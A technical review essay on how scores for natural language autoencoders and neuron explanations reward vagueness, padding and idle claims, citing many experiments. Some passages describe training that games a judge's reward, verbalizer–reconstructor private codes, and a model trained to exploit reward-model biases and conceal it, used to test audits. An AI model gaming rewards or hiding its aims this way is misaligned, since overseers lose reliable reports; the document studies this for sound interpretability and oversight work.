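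The other text ends with a list of music genres: indie, folk, psychedelic. The ordinary NLA described an indie music blog in Washington, DC, and suggested two genres that might come next. The other NLA described a "music listing involving release or artist context" and suggested ten genres, including indie rock twice. The second description was vaguer, and it was padded with alternatives, which gave it more chances to include the right answer.

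The researchers limited the accuracy reward to the last 50 rounds because of these results. The shorter phase still made the descriptions slightly vaguer, and a language-model judge's average vagueness score rose from 3.2 to 3.6.

Vagueness increased even though Bazzani and Mossing instructed the judge in the 50-round phase to give almost no credit for vague truths. They also instructed it to penalize wrong claims heavily and to prefer a short description without errors to a rich one with some, which may explain the increase. If a claim has a 28% chance of being true, the rate for entities in the Opus 4.6 NLA, it is worth including only if the reward for being right is at least 2.6 times the penalty for being wrong. For details, at 24%, the ratio is 3.2. Making better guesses would also raise the reward, but leaving claims out is probably easier to learn. Bazzani and Mossing do not say whether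 the earlier experiment used the same instructions, so its reward may have encouraged vagueness even more.

This reward gives an NLA limited to 150 tokens little incentive to describe what the model believes or intends, because the judge cannot check such claims. Under the instructions, uncheckable claims should neither raise nor lower the score, but a description made up mostly of them gets the lowest score.

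*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simpler reward. The author trained an NLA on Qwen 3.6-27B and rewarded the share of names and numbers in its descriptions that also appeared in the source text. This share rose from 0.12 to 0.42 over 800 training steps, while the reconstruction score rose from 0.41 to 0.42.

The share of correct names can also rise because an NLA names fewer things. If a description contains eight names and one is right, deleting five wrong ones raises the share from 0.13 to 0.33. The post does not report how many names the descriptions contained before and after training. But the author had earlier found that replacing names and numbers with others of the same kind hurt reconstruction about three times as much as changing the themes. So if the NLA had dropped most of its names, the reconstruction score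 would probably have fallen, unless the reconstructor had learned to reconstruct activations without them.

### Could the vaguer descriptions be more honest?

A single activation may not contain the details that an NLA tends to write about. If so, moving to general claims is good calibration, because the description is only as specific as the evidence allows. The Cornell example supports this view. A reader who sees "likely university setting" learns less than the full text would tell them, but is better off than one who believes the event was at Berkeley or Loyola.

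The way NLAs are first trained also makes this plausible. They learn from summaries written by a model that could read the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told that model to be specific and precise, and encouraged it to include examples. The NLA then has to produce the same kind of description from one activation. If the activation lacks the details, the NLA can only match the style by inventing them, which a penalty for false claims would correct.

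But activations can contain more detail than a decoder initially extracts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rewrite a passage of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. A separate model then used only the rewritten text to answer one question about the gist of the original and one about a detail. The paper counts "an award ceremony was held" as an error if the original gives the ceremony's name, date and host.

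The training rewarded rewrites that allowed correct answers to both questions and matched the names and numbers in the original. The matching score penalised missing names as well as invented ones. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of this training raised the detail score from 0.50 to 0.62 and the gist score from 0.42 to 0.59. Each passage still had only one activation, so the rewriting model must have become better at using it. An NLA may therefore be able to make fewer mistakes without making its claims more general, at least on short passages.

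The rewrites also became longer and more repetitive. The share of rewrites in which repeated four-token sequences made up at least half the text rose from 0.6% before this training to 28% afterwards, and from 0.3% to 56% with activations from a larger Mistral model. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the reward includes nothing to discourage repetition, so even a reward that favours correct details can encourage a different kind of padding.

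The calibration argument is convincing for names that the NLA made up. However, as the example of the 27 kings shows, it does not justify dropping every claim that is more likely to be false than true. An honest description could include "possibly Jungjong", provided that claims marked "possibly" are true about as often as readers would expect. The vague descriptions in Bazzani and Mossing's examples rarely include such a specific guess about the text itself.

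### How to tell calibration from padding

A vagueness score cannot answer this question, because a description may be vague for good reasons. Reconstruction scores don't help much either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that compares the true account of an activation with other accounts. The true account scored better in every comparison with accounts of different activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent alternatives that falsified one to four of its claims.

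Lek and colleagues use a more promising measure, which they call hard-negative separation. They pair each text with a very similar one and write a question that the two texts answer differently. For example, one text might say that Alice lent Bob a book, and the other that Bob lent Alice a book. A language model then answers "Who lent the book?" using only an NLA description. The separation is

log (p / r),

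where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer when it reads the description of the right text, and r is the probability when it reads the description of the other text. If both descriptions say only that someone lent a book, p and r are equal and the separation is zero. A true but generic description therefore earns nothing.

The separation is the gain from reading the right description instead of none, plus the harm from reading the wrong one. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 without a description, 0.9 with the right one and 0.2 with the wrong one. The gain is log (0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59, and the harm is log (0.5 / 0.2), or 0.92. In the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, the harm made up most of the separation. If an NLA wrote more cautious descriptions, the wrong ones would mislead readers less, so the separation could fall even if readers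 learned just as much from the right ones. The gain is therefore the better measure of what a reader would lose from the added caution.

Comparing the gain with the false claims before and after a change in training would separate the three cases.

| What changed | Share of claims that are false | Number of false claims | Gain from the right description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: the NLA dropped details it had invented | Falls | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
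| Lost detail: the NLA dropped details it could have read from the activation | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Padding: the NLA added safe claims | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Lek and colleagues obtained a result close to the one in the first row without rewarding truth. They replaced the usual reconstructor with one that uses the description to remove noise from a corrupted copy of the activation. This rewards a description for ruling out possible activations even when the average of those that remain is unchanged. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 9 to 17 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and the gain from the right description was about the same.

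Bazzani and Mossing's 50-round phase also looks more like calibration than lost detail, because most of their other tests showed no meaningful decline. Their longer experiment is harder to classify. False claims became less common, but a judge's vagueness score does not measure whether the descriptions lost details that were available in the activation. A decoder like the one Zhao and colleagues trained could help check this. If it recovered "Cornell" from the same activation that the NLA described as "likely university setting", the detail was available and the NLA had left it out.

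## Can a description reconstruct an activation while most of its claims do no work?

An NLA's description can reconstruct an activation well even when most of its specific claims have no measurable effect on the reconstruction. An audit of one released NLA detected an effect for only about 2% of such claims. Adding a claim that has no effect could raise the fraction of claims confirmed, but it cannot raise the reconstruction score. That score still applies to the whole description, including the claims that contributed nothing to it.

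### Why an ignored claim costs nothing

Write h for the activation, z for the description and R(z) for the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and train both models to make the squared distance ‖h − R(z)‖² as small as possible on average. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

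where h̄ is the average activation. This is the scale on which their finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. If the squared distance averages 0.15, and always guessing h̄ would give 0.50, the FVE is 0.70.

Neither formula has a term for single claims. Suppose the verbalizer adds a claim that shifts the rebuilt activation by d. If e is the error before the addition, h − R(z), the squared distance changes by

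‖e − d‖² − ‖e‖² = ‖d‖² − 2 e·d.

If the claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, d is zero and so is the change. The description gets the same reward with or without the claim, so training favours neither version. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A claim improves the score only if it moves the rebuilt activation closer to the real one. A small shift at right angles to the error barely lowers the score. For example, a shift of 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to the squared distance.

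Implied claims are especially easy for the reconstructor to ignore. It learns by regression, so its best output for a description is the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes that description. Suppose the verbalizer adds "the text names a place" whenever it has written "the text names a French city". The extra sentence doesn't change which activations are grouped together, so their average stays the same. Even a false claim can improve the reconstruction more than an implied one. If the verbalizer tends to write "Berkeley" for one kind of university text and "Loyola" for another, the name helps the reconstructor even when the text is about Cornell.

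### What keeps padding in check

A description must fit into fewer than 500 tokens, so a useless sentence can take space from a useful one. This discourages padding only if the description is close to the limit and the verbalizer could write something better. The instructions also set a rough quota. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude for four or five features when it wrote the summaries for the first stage of training, and the verbalizer's fixed prompt specifies four or five snippets however much the activation contains.

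The penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style is another restraint. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token with those it gave after the first stage, and grows as they diverge. This discourages text that only the reconstructor could decode, but it may also preserve padding. If the verbalizer initially describes the genre of every text, omitting those descriptions incurs the penalty, so doing so helps only if using the freed tokens for other claims improves reconstruction enough to outweigh it.

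### Which planted statements training removed

In one experiment, researchers taught an NLA to end every description with a sentence about Carthage. In another, they planted statements that were harder to remove, using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and changing only the summaries that Claude wrote for the first stage.

In one version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into everything it wrote, for example by comparing an unfinished list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, 9% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did. The metaphors took up tokens without helping to distinguish activations.

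In the other version, Claude wrote related but false summaries of the passage. When summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Reinforcement learning hardly corrected this. A judge found 0.08% of the NLA's claims plausible at the start and 0.7% at the end, compared with 7.6% for an NLA that had started from ordinary summaries. Yet the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, with FVEs of 0.68 and 0.70. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites these results as a sign that reconstruction does not select against false claims.

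Unlike the fixed sentence about Carthage, the false statements varied with the passage, and a reconstructor can learn which activations go with which falsehoods.

A simpler explanation is that only a small part of each description mattered. Even when told to write nothing true, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The researchers cite earlier work on three-paragraph descriptions whose last paragraph deals with the final token. Removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. The researchers also trained an NLA on the final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after a shorter training run.

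Training removed the sentence about Carthage but kept two paragraphs that made little difference. The style penalty alone cannot be the reason, because the Carthage sentence was also part of the initial style. Training may have kept the two paragraphs because they carry a little information about the activation, even if the final paragraph already conveys most of it.

### Deleting claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions written by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, the error grew more when they removed a true claim than when they removed a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text increased it more than removing an unrelated one. These differences were noisy within individual texts, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

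Šekrst and Geld think the reconstructor was responding to how close a claim was to the right subject, not to whether it was true. A false claim about the right Korean dynasty still points to roughly the right activation, while a claim about cooking does not. True claims work better because they tend to be the closest.

A deletion test can also underestimate how much overlapping claims matter. If a description mentions the Joseon dynasty twice, deleting either mention makes the reconstruction only slightly worse because the other remains, but deleting both might make it much worse. One mention is redundant, even though the information they share may be essential.

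Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed whole descriptions. The FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their bullet points, but it fell substantially when they condensed them to two or three sentences. So the longer text in these NLAs contains something the reconstructor uses. But the summaries may have lost a few important details along with a lot of padding, so the test cannot show how much of the missing text was useful.

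### Replacing claims with false ones

Dingeto audited a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing claims instead of deleting them. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of ordinary web text, and another model replaced each with a false alternative.

Dingeto's reconstruction score is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and real activations, adjusted so that 0 means a match no better than with an unrelated activation and 1 means a perfect match. It is therefore not directly comparable with the FVE. The unaltered descriptions scored 0.84. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a set threshold.

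| Version of the NLA | Drop above 0.02 | Drop above 0.05 | Drop above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned on its best-grounded descriptions | 4.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with a grounding reward | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

At the middle threshold, 2.1% is about 32 of the 1,517 claims, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 2.9%. The editing model used for the audit changed only the intended claim in 99.3% of cases. Another model that Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold.

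The descriptions could reconstruct well because the score came from their gist. When Dingeto masked all the content words, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.04, but a paraphrase scored 0.75. Changing one detail usually doesn't change the gist. For instance, a description that names the wrong Joseon king still conveys Korea, monarchy and the right period.

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because reconstruction can miss information that the activation encodes. In a control, Dingeto appended candidate topics to the description and ranked them by how well they reconstructed the activation. This identified the topic that the activation encoded only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, their true share would be about 7.5%. This estimate is rough because the control added topics, while the audit changed details.

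Small contributions can also add up without any claim passing the threshold. If 20 claims contributed equally to a score of 0.84, each would account for about 0.04, and none would meet the 0.05 threshold to count as grounded.

The low figure may reflect invented claims more than padding. Dingeto trained simple linear probes to read information directly from the activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time. This suggests that the activations had lost most of the details, so the NLA could only guess at them. In a related test, about 75% of this NLA's claims were false. If that rate also holds for the audited claims, most of those without a measurable effect are errors, and at most about a quarter are padding rather than errors.

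### False claims that do work

A claim can affect the reconstruction and still be wrong. Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories whose facts were all known, and found that the verbalizer and the reconstructor had come to use wrong words as a private code. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Changing "mirror" to another object lowered the score by 0.11, while changing "Mia", which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01.

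Such codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of grounded claims in the coded parts fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded. A second reconstructor can therefore help distinguish claims that convey their ordinary meaning from those that work only as signals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such codes in their Claude NLAs, where paraphrased descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the originals.

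### Rewarding grounded text

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction: fine-tuning on the descriptions that scored best for grounding, and reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward but did not improve results on the separate audit, where the small differences in the table were within the margin of error.

The reward measured grounding clause by clause, so the verbalizer could raise it by merging sentences, and apparently did. Suppose a description has four clauses and only one affects the reconstruction, so one clause in four is grounded. If the verbalizer joins the clauses in pairs, one in two is grounded, although the claims haven't changed. This is the reverse of splitting a true claim to raise the confirmed fraction. Both work because the writer influences how many units the scorer counts.

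The verbalizer may also have had few better descriptions to learn from. When Dingeto used a judge to choose the most truthful of five descriptions of each activation, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. The judge selected for truth rather than grounding, but if well-grounded descriptions are similarly rare, rewarding them will achieve little.

### Picking out an activation without describing it correctly

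Descriptions that mainly convey gist should be good at distinguishing different texts but poor at distinguishing two accounts of the same text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested both abilities in one released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The activations came from 40 real chatbot conversations, two tokens before the end of each.

The study used the NLA's own reconstructor to turn each candidate account into an activation, and scored an account higher if its activation was closer to the real one. This favours the NLA, because a human reader never has the real activation to compare with and has not trained alongside the verbalizer.

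Given a description, the judge chose the right activation from all 40 candidates 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Chalnev, who had earlier developed a similar method independently, reported 95.7% success with 1,000 candidates. According to the study, Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

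For the harder test, another model changed one claim in each description and kept nearly everything else the same. In one case it changed only "trademark" to "copyright". A language-model judge confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of these rewrites. In the others, the new word was often a near-synonym. The study used only the confirmed rewrites, which covered 35 conversations.

The original description beat its altered version in 60.2% of comparisons (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which is consistent with either guessing or a modest ability to tell the two apart. The altered descriptions were almost exactly as good as the originals at picking out the right activation, with a success rate of 0.949.

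Geometry explains why a false claim barely increases the reconstruction error. The reconstructor already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moved the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so it added little to the distance from the real activation. On average, a description with one altered claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

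Truth may have made a difference. The original won about 60% of comparisons against rivals with an altered claim, but only 48% to 51% when the researcher replaced a word in one of six ways that did not deliberately make a claim false. However, the intervals overlap, and the researcher had predicted the opposite.

The design assumes that the original description is true, but most claims were false or unsupported in the released NLAs that Lek and colleagues checked. If the altered claim was already false, the rewrite replaced one falsehood with another, and the original should win only half the time. If 20% of the altered claims were true to begin with, the original would be expected to win only 60% of the comparisons (20% + 80%/2), even if the reconstructor always did better with true claims. This calculation does not explain the result away, because the rewrites may have targeted broader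 claims that were true more often. Repeating the test only with claims that the conversation confirms would settle the matter.

The study was also limited to facts about the conversation. An NLA might do better or worse with claims about what the model intends, which are harder to check.

### The argument that NLAs identify without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is the test itself. They consider an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the activation's role in producing the output, but a sentence only has to identify the activation to reconstruct it.

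One example is a description that says a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second claim leaves the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose changes the score only to the extent that the new words shift the reconstructed activation. Altering the state and observing the model's output could distinguish the true account from the false one.

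In this example, the score depends entirely on the clause that identifies the activation, not on the clause that a reader most wants to know about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text, so their results don't show whether claims about the model's purposes affect the score. Dingeto's audit of the released NLA also concerned the specifics of a text. We therefore don't know how often a description contains an explanatory clause that has no effect on the score.

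In some experiments, changing a claim in an explanation changed the model's output. In one, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt the activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word picked out a state that affected the output. But they point out that the experiment established this, not the reconstruction score, and that the state might represent the instructions rather than a belief about them.

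### Can mostly idle descriptions still help an audit?

The best reply to this argument is that one unexpected and correct claim can justify an investigation, and the auditor can discard the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs in roughly this way, as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

The researchers tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent noticed a quirk, such as chocolate in a recipe where it did not belong, and found descriptions that attributed it to known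 biases of reward models. Few activations would prompt such a phrase, so it carries a lot of information even if it appears among many claims that don't help reconstruct the activation.

The NLA helped agents connect a quirk to its cause but did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found. It helped agents that could search all the training data, though those agents mostly looked in data from later stages of training. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because a simple search there quickly turned up the documents describing the biases.

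Another experiment suggests that stray claims need not cause many false alarms. To test whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated that suspicion. Each description could be up to 500 tokens long, so an invented claim anywhere in up to 25,000 tokens of text could trigger a flag. Yet they flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts.

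Šekrst and Geld object that checking a hypothesis by other means is hardest where it matters most. In the auditing test, the researchers knew the right answer because others had planted it. When an NLA's output points to a hidden aim in a production model, there may be no comparable way to check whether the model has one.

An NLA can be useful in audits even if its reconstruction score (FVE) doesn't measure that usefulness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an analysis by Anurin of released NLAs, in which reinforcement learning raised the FVE while the descriptions' success at revealing planted behaviours fell or fluctuated. An auditor choosing between two NLAs would learn more from how often each exposes a planted behaviour than from comparing their FVEs.

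## Does extra detail raise the fit of a simulator or classifier?

Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores depend on how well a model predicts the feature's activity from the whole explanation, not on the number of claims. An added sentence can raise or lower the score only by changing a prediction. A paraphrase or an implied claim usually doesn't change any predictions, much as an NLA's reconstructor can leave a claim unused without making the reconstruction worse. Redundant detail can help if the model would not have inferred it, and wrong detail can hurt.

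### How simulation scoring works

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring in 2023, together with their automated explanations of neurons. The simulator typically makes its predictions on a scale from 0 to 10, and the correlation that serves as the score is Pearson's. Chen gives the version in OpenAI's released code, which pools the tokens of all the test passages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ).

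Here a is the true activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

Doubling every prediction, or adding 1 to each, leaves the correlation r unchanged. So if adding "fires strongly" to an explanation only makes the simulator raise all its predictions in the same proportion, the score stays the same.

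### A ten-token example

Suppose the test has ten tokens. The feature's activation is 8 on "Paris", 6 on "Lyon" and 0 on the other eight, including "London". The table shows the score for several explanations, assuming the simulator predicts 10 on every token that fits the explanation and 0 on the rest.

| Explanation: "It fires on …" | Tokens predicted active | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | 0.78 |
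| "Paris and Lyon" | Paris, Lyon | 0.99 |
| "the names of French cities" | Paris, Lyon | 0.99 |
| "the names of French cities, which are place names" | Paris, Lyon | 0.99 |
| "Paris, Lyon and London" | Paris, Lyon, London | 0.75 |

A writer who started with "Paris" and copied "Lyon" from the example passages would raise the score from 0.78 to 0.99 without finding any general rule. The two-word list scores as well as the statement about French cities, although only the statement lets a reader predict the response to "Nantes". Copying is risky, however, because adding one wrong word, "London", lowers the score below that of "Paris" alone.

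Adding "Lyon" to the explanation "Paris" gives the reader new information, so it isn't padding. Adding it to "the names of French cities" is redundant for most readers, but it can still raise the score, and it does so most with the weakest simulators. If the simulator recognises only Paris as a French city, "the names of French cities" scores 0.78, and adding "such as Lyon" raises the score to 0.99.

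### Why held-out passages limit the gain

Researchers try to score explanations on held-out passages, which they did not show to the model that wrote the explanation. Suppose the test has ten tokens, with activations of 7 on "Lyon", 6 on "Nantes", 5 on "Lille" and 0 on the rest. "Paris and Lyon" now scores 0.62, while "the names of French cities" still scores 0.99.

The copied word still has some value because "Lyon" happens to appear again. Words recur in ordinary text, so a list of common words often does well on new passages. If a feature fires almost entirely on a few words, listing them may also be the best description available.

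This protection works only if the explainer hasn't seen the test passages. Delphi is an open-source library that many researchers use for detection and fuzzing. Chen found that it uses the same random seed to pick examples for the explainer and for the test, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. A detail copied from one of those ten could raise the score even if it applied to no other example.

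### Credit for recognising the topic

Because the simulation score pools tokens from different passages, an explanation can earn credit for identifying the active passages even if it doesn't identify the active tokens. Suppose we add a second passage of ten tokens to the original ten, and the feature is silent on all of the new tokens. The explanation "It fires in texts about France" might lead the simulator to predict 5 on every token of the first passage and 0 on every token of the second. These predictions score 0.33, even though they are the same for "Paris" as for "the".

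OpenAI's test sets combine passages on which a neuron is most active with passages chosen at random. For 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, Chen scored predictions that give every token its passage's true average activation. These predictions scored 0.288 on average, compared with 0.160 for the GPT-4 simulations that OpenAI published. A real simulator doesn't have the true averages, so 0.288 is the highest average score it could get just by telling passages apart.

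Part of that could be obtained without any activations. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active passages first, and predicting activity on only those five scored 0.227. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so this result does not show how it reached its own score.

Chen also splits the simulation score into a part from ranking tokens within passages and a part from telling passages apart. Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers, scored 0.197 on the same neurons. It beat GPT-4 by 0.037, and about 0.027 of that lead came from telling passages apart. A writer could raise an explanation's score in the same way by adding a broad remark about topic. Reporting the within-passage part separately would expose such a gain.

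### Detection and fuzzing

Detection asks for a yes or no about each whole passage, and fuzzing about the marked tokens in it. For both, researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is

½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected).

Always giving the same answer scores 0.50, as does guessing.

Suppose a detection test for the French-city feature has ten active passages and ten inactive ones. The inactive passages may be random text or near misses that mention German cities and French rivers. The table gives results for an imaginary scorer that reads carefully but makes occasional mistakes.

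| Explanation | Active passages accepted | Random passages accepted | Score | Near misses accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It fires on the names of French cities" | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.95 | 1 of 10 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus "It fires on some place names" | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.95 | 1 of 10 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus "but only in passages about travel" | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 |
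| "It fires on place names" | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.95 | 9 of 10 | 0.55 |

The implied claim in the second row has no effect if the scorer interprets it correctly. A scorer that misreads it might accept German cities, and then a true sentence would lower the score. The false restriction in the third row lowers the score on either test.

The vague explanation in the last row does as well as the correct one when the inactive passages are random. Place names are rare in random text, so the vague explanation causes only one false alarm, and it catches one more active passage than the correct explanation does. The vague explanation does worse only when the inactive passages contain something that it covers but that does not activate the feature.

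Fuzzing can penalize narrow explanations more heavily. Van der Ben and colleagues instructed their scorer to count a passage as correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. If an explanation covers "Paris" but not "Lyon", and both are marked in a passage, the scorer should reject the whole passage.

### Which tests favour broad or narrow explanations

Generation tests ask a model to write new text from the explanation, then run that text through the network to see whether it activates the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that these tests penalise explanations that are too broad, because much of the new text falls outside what the feature responds to. A slightly narrow explanation does well, since everything written from it should activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing tolerate slightly broad explanations but penalise those that are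 too narrow, because they miss passages that activate the feature.

The same addition can therefore raise one score and lower another. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, describe a feature that responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", for which the automatic description was simply "belt". They compute three scores that are relevant here:

- **Clarity** measures how reliably text written from the description activates the feature more than random text does.
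- **Responsiveness** measures how well activation separates natural passages that contain the described concept from those that don't.
- **Purity** measures how far the feature's strongest activations are confined to passages that contain the concept.

The description "belt" had low clarity because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. Its responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages on which the feature fired contained the word. Adding the idiom would probably raise clarity a lot and barely change the other two. But a description can be broad enough to score poorly on all three measures, as Puri and colleagues show with another feature.

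A long list of specifics can also raise an explanation's score on a generation test. To train its explainer, *SAEExplainer* has a model write several texts from an explanation and uses the highest activation among them as the score. For a feature about the programming language Dart, the detailed explanation named a core library, a particular file, a class and two programming concepts. One text written from it mentioned all of them in a single sentence and reached an activation of 135.5, above the feature's previously recorded maximum of 80.6.

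That explanation was far better than Neuronpedia's broad label. But when only the highest activation counts, a wrong detail does little to lower the score as long as another detail in the list works. Readers can't tell from the score which of the five details were needed, so they might believe that all of them matter.

Puri and colleagues write that simulation scoring tends to favour broad, high-level explanations, but they state this as background and do not test it directly. One reason for such a tendency would be that simulation gives credit for recognising a topic. In their own experiment, Puri and colleagues examined descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by an explainer that other researchers had trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. Many neurons had low purity despite high simulation scores. The top tenth by simulation score were only marginally better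 than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

The way explanations are generated can also make them broader. Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and colleagues in which showing the explainer more example passages raised scores slightly, possibly because the explanations became more general rather than more accurate.

### Informative detail that earns nothing

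A new and true detail can also raise the simulation score without raising the detection score. Suppose an explanation of the ten-token feature adds that it fires more strongly on "Paris" than on "Lyon". If the simulator then predicts 8 for "Paris" and 6 for "Lyon", the simulation score rises from 0.99 to 1.00. If the explanation reverses the order and the simulator predicts 6 and 8, the score falls to 0.95. In detection, the classifier predicts only whether the feature fires, so the true and false details should score the same.

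*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tested this with 80 synthetic features, each built to activate strongly on one kind of passage, moderately on another and not at all on a third. Each feature had two explanations of similar length. Both were right about which kinds of passage activate the feature, but one swapped the strong and moderate kinds. The researchers checked how often each scoring method gave the correct explanation the higher score.

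Their own method, which asks a model to rank three passages by activation strength, succeeded for all 80 features. Predicting strength on a numerical scale, as a simulator does, succeeded for 67. Tests that use only yes-or-no answers, including a version of fuzzing, succeeded for at most 22.

These tests failed in different ways. Binary detection succeeded 58% of the time if a tie counts as half a success. Since it had at most 22 outright successes, it must have given the two explanations equal scores for most of the features. The version of fuzzing tested succeeded only 24% of the time on the same measure, so it preferred the reversed explanation more often than the correct one.

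The ranking method had an advantage here because it tests exactly the point on which the two explanations differ. The fuzzing test was also the researchers' own adaptation, so standard fuzzing might do better. The poor result for yes-or-no tests is still expected, since both explanations lead to the same correct predictions about when the feature fires.

Simulation can also miss differences in activation strength. It often divides a feature's range into ten equal steps up to the highest recorded activation. If one unusual passage activates the feature at 100 while most reach 4 or 8, then 4 and 8 both fall in the lowest step, and a correct claim about which passages activate it more strongly doesn't raise the score.

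Rare triggers cause a similar problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 90% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, an explanation that mentions only Socrates has perfect accuracy, so correctly adding Los Angeles cannot improve it.

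### Fit that owes nothing to the explanation

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation's content. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The active excerpts were 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token. Fuzzing marks the most active tokens in these excerpts, so it almost always marked the middle one. In the inactive excerpts, the pipeline marked the same few positions every time, and these hardly ever included the middle.

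A rule that ignores the explanation can use this pattern by answering "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark. If x is the share of active excerpts with a mark there and y is the share of inactive ones, the rule's balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + x − y). Chen found that the rule scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the explanations.

One weakness of the comparison is that the stored runs do not record which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code, but had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the inactive excerpts were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

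A second rule used only the number of marks, not the positions, and scored 0.969. Inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. In a smaller set of 27 newer runs on a Gemma model, where the strongest activation could fall anywhere, the middle-token rule scored only 0.552, but counting marks scored 0.981.

The success of these rules doesn't prove that the language models used the same shortcuts. Chen checked 16 excerpts on which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and three language models got nearly all of them right. The evidence on counting marks is less clear. The models were somewhat more accurate on features where the counting rule also did well, but this could be because those features fire more sharply and are easier to judge.

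A scorer trained on such data can learn to predict activations without the explanation. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from explanations and excerpts, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of that. So whether an explanation was precise, vague or padded could make little difference to that scorer's results.

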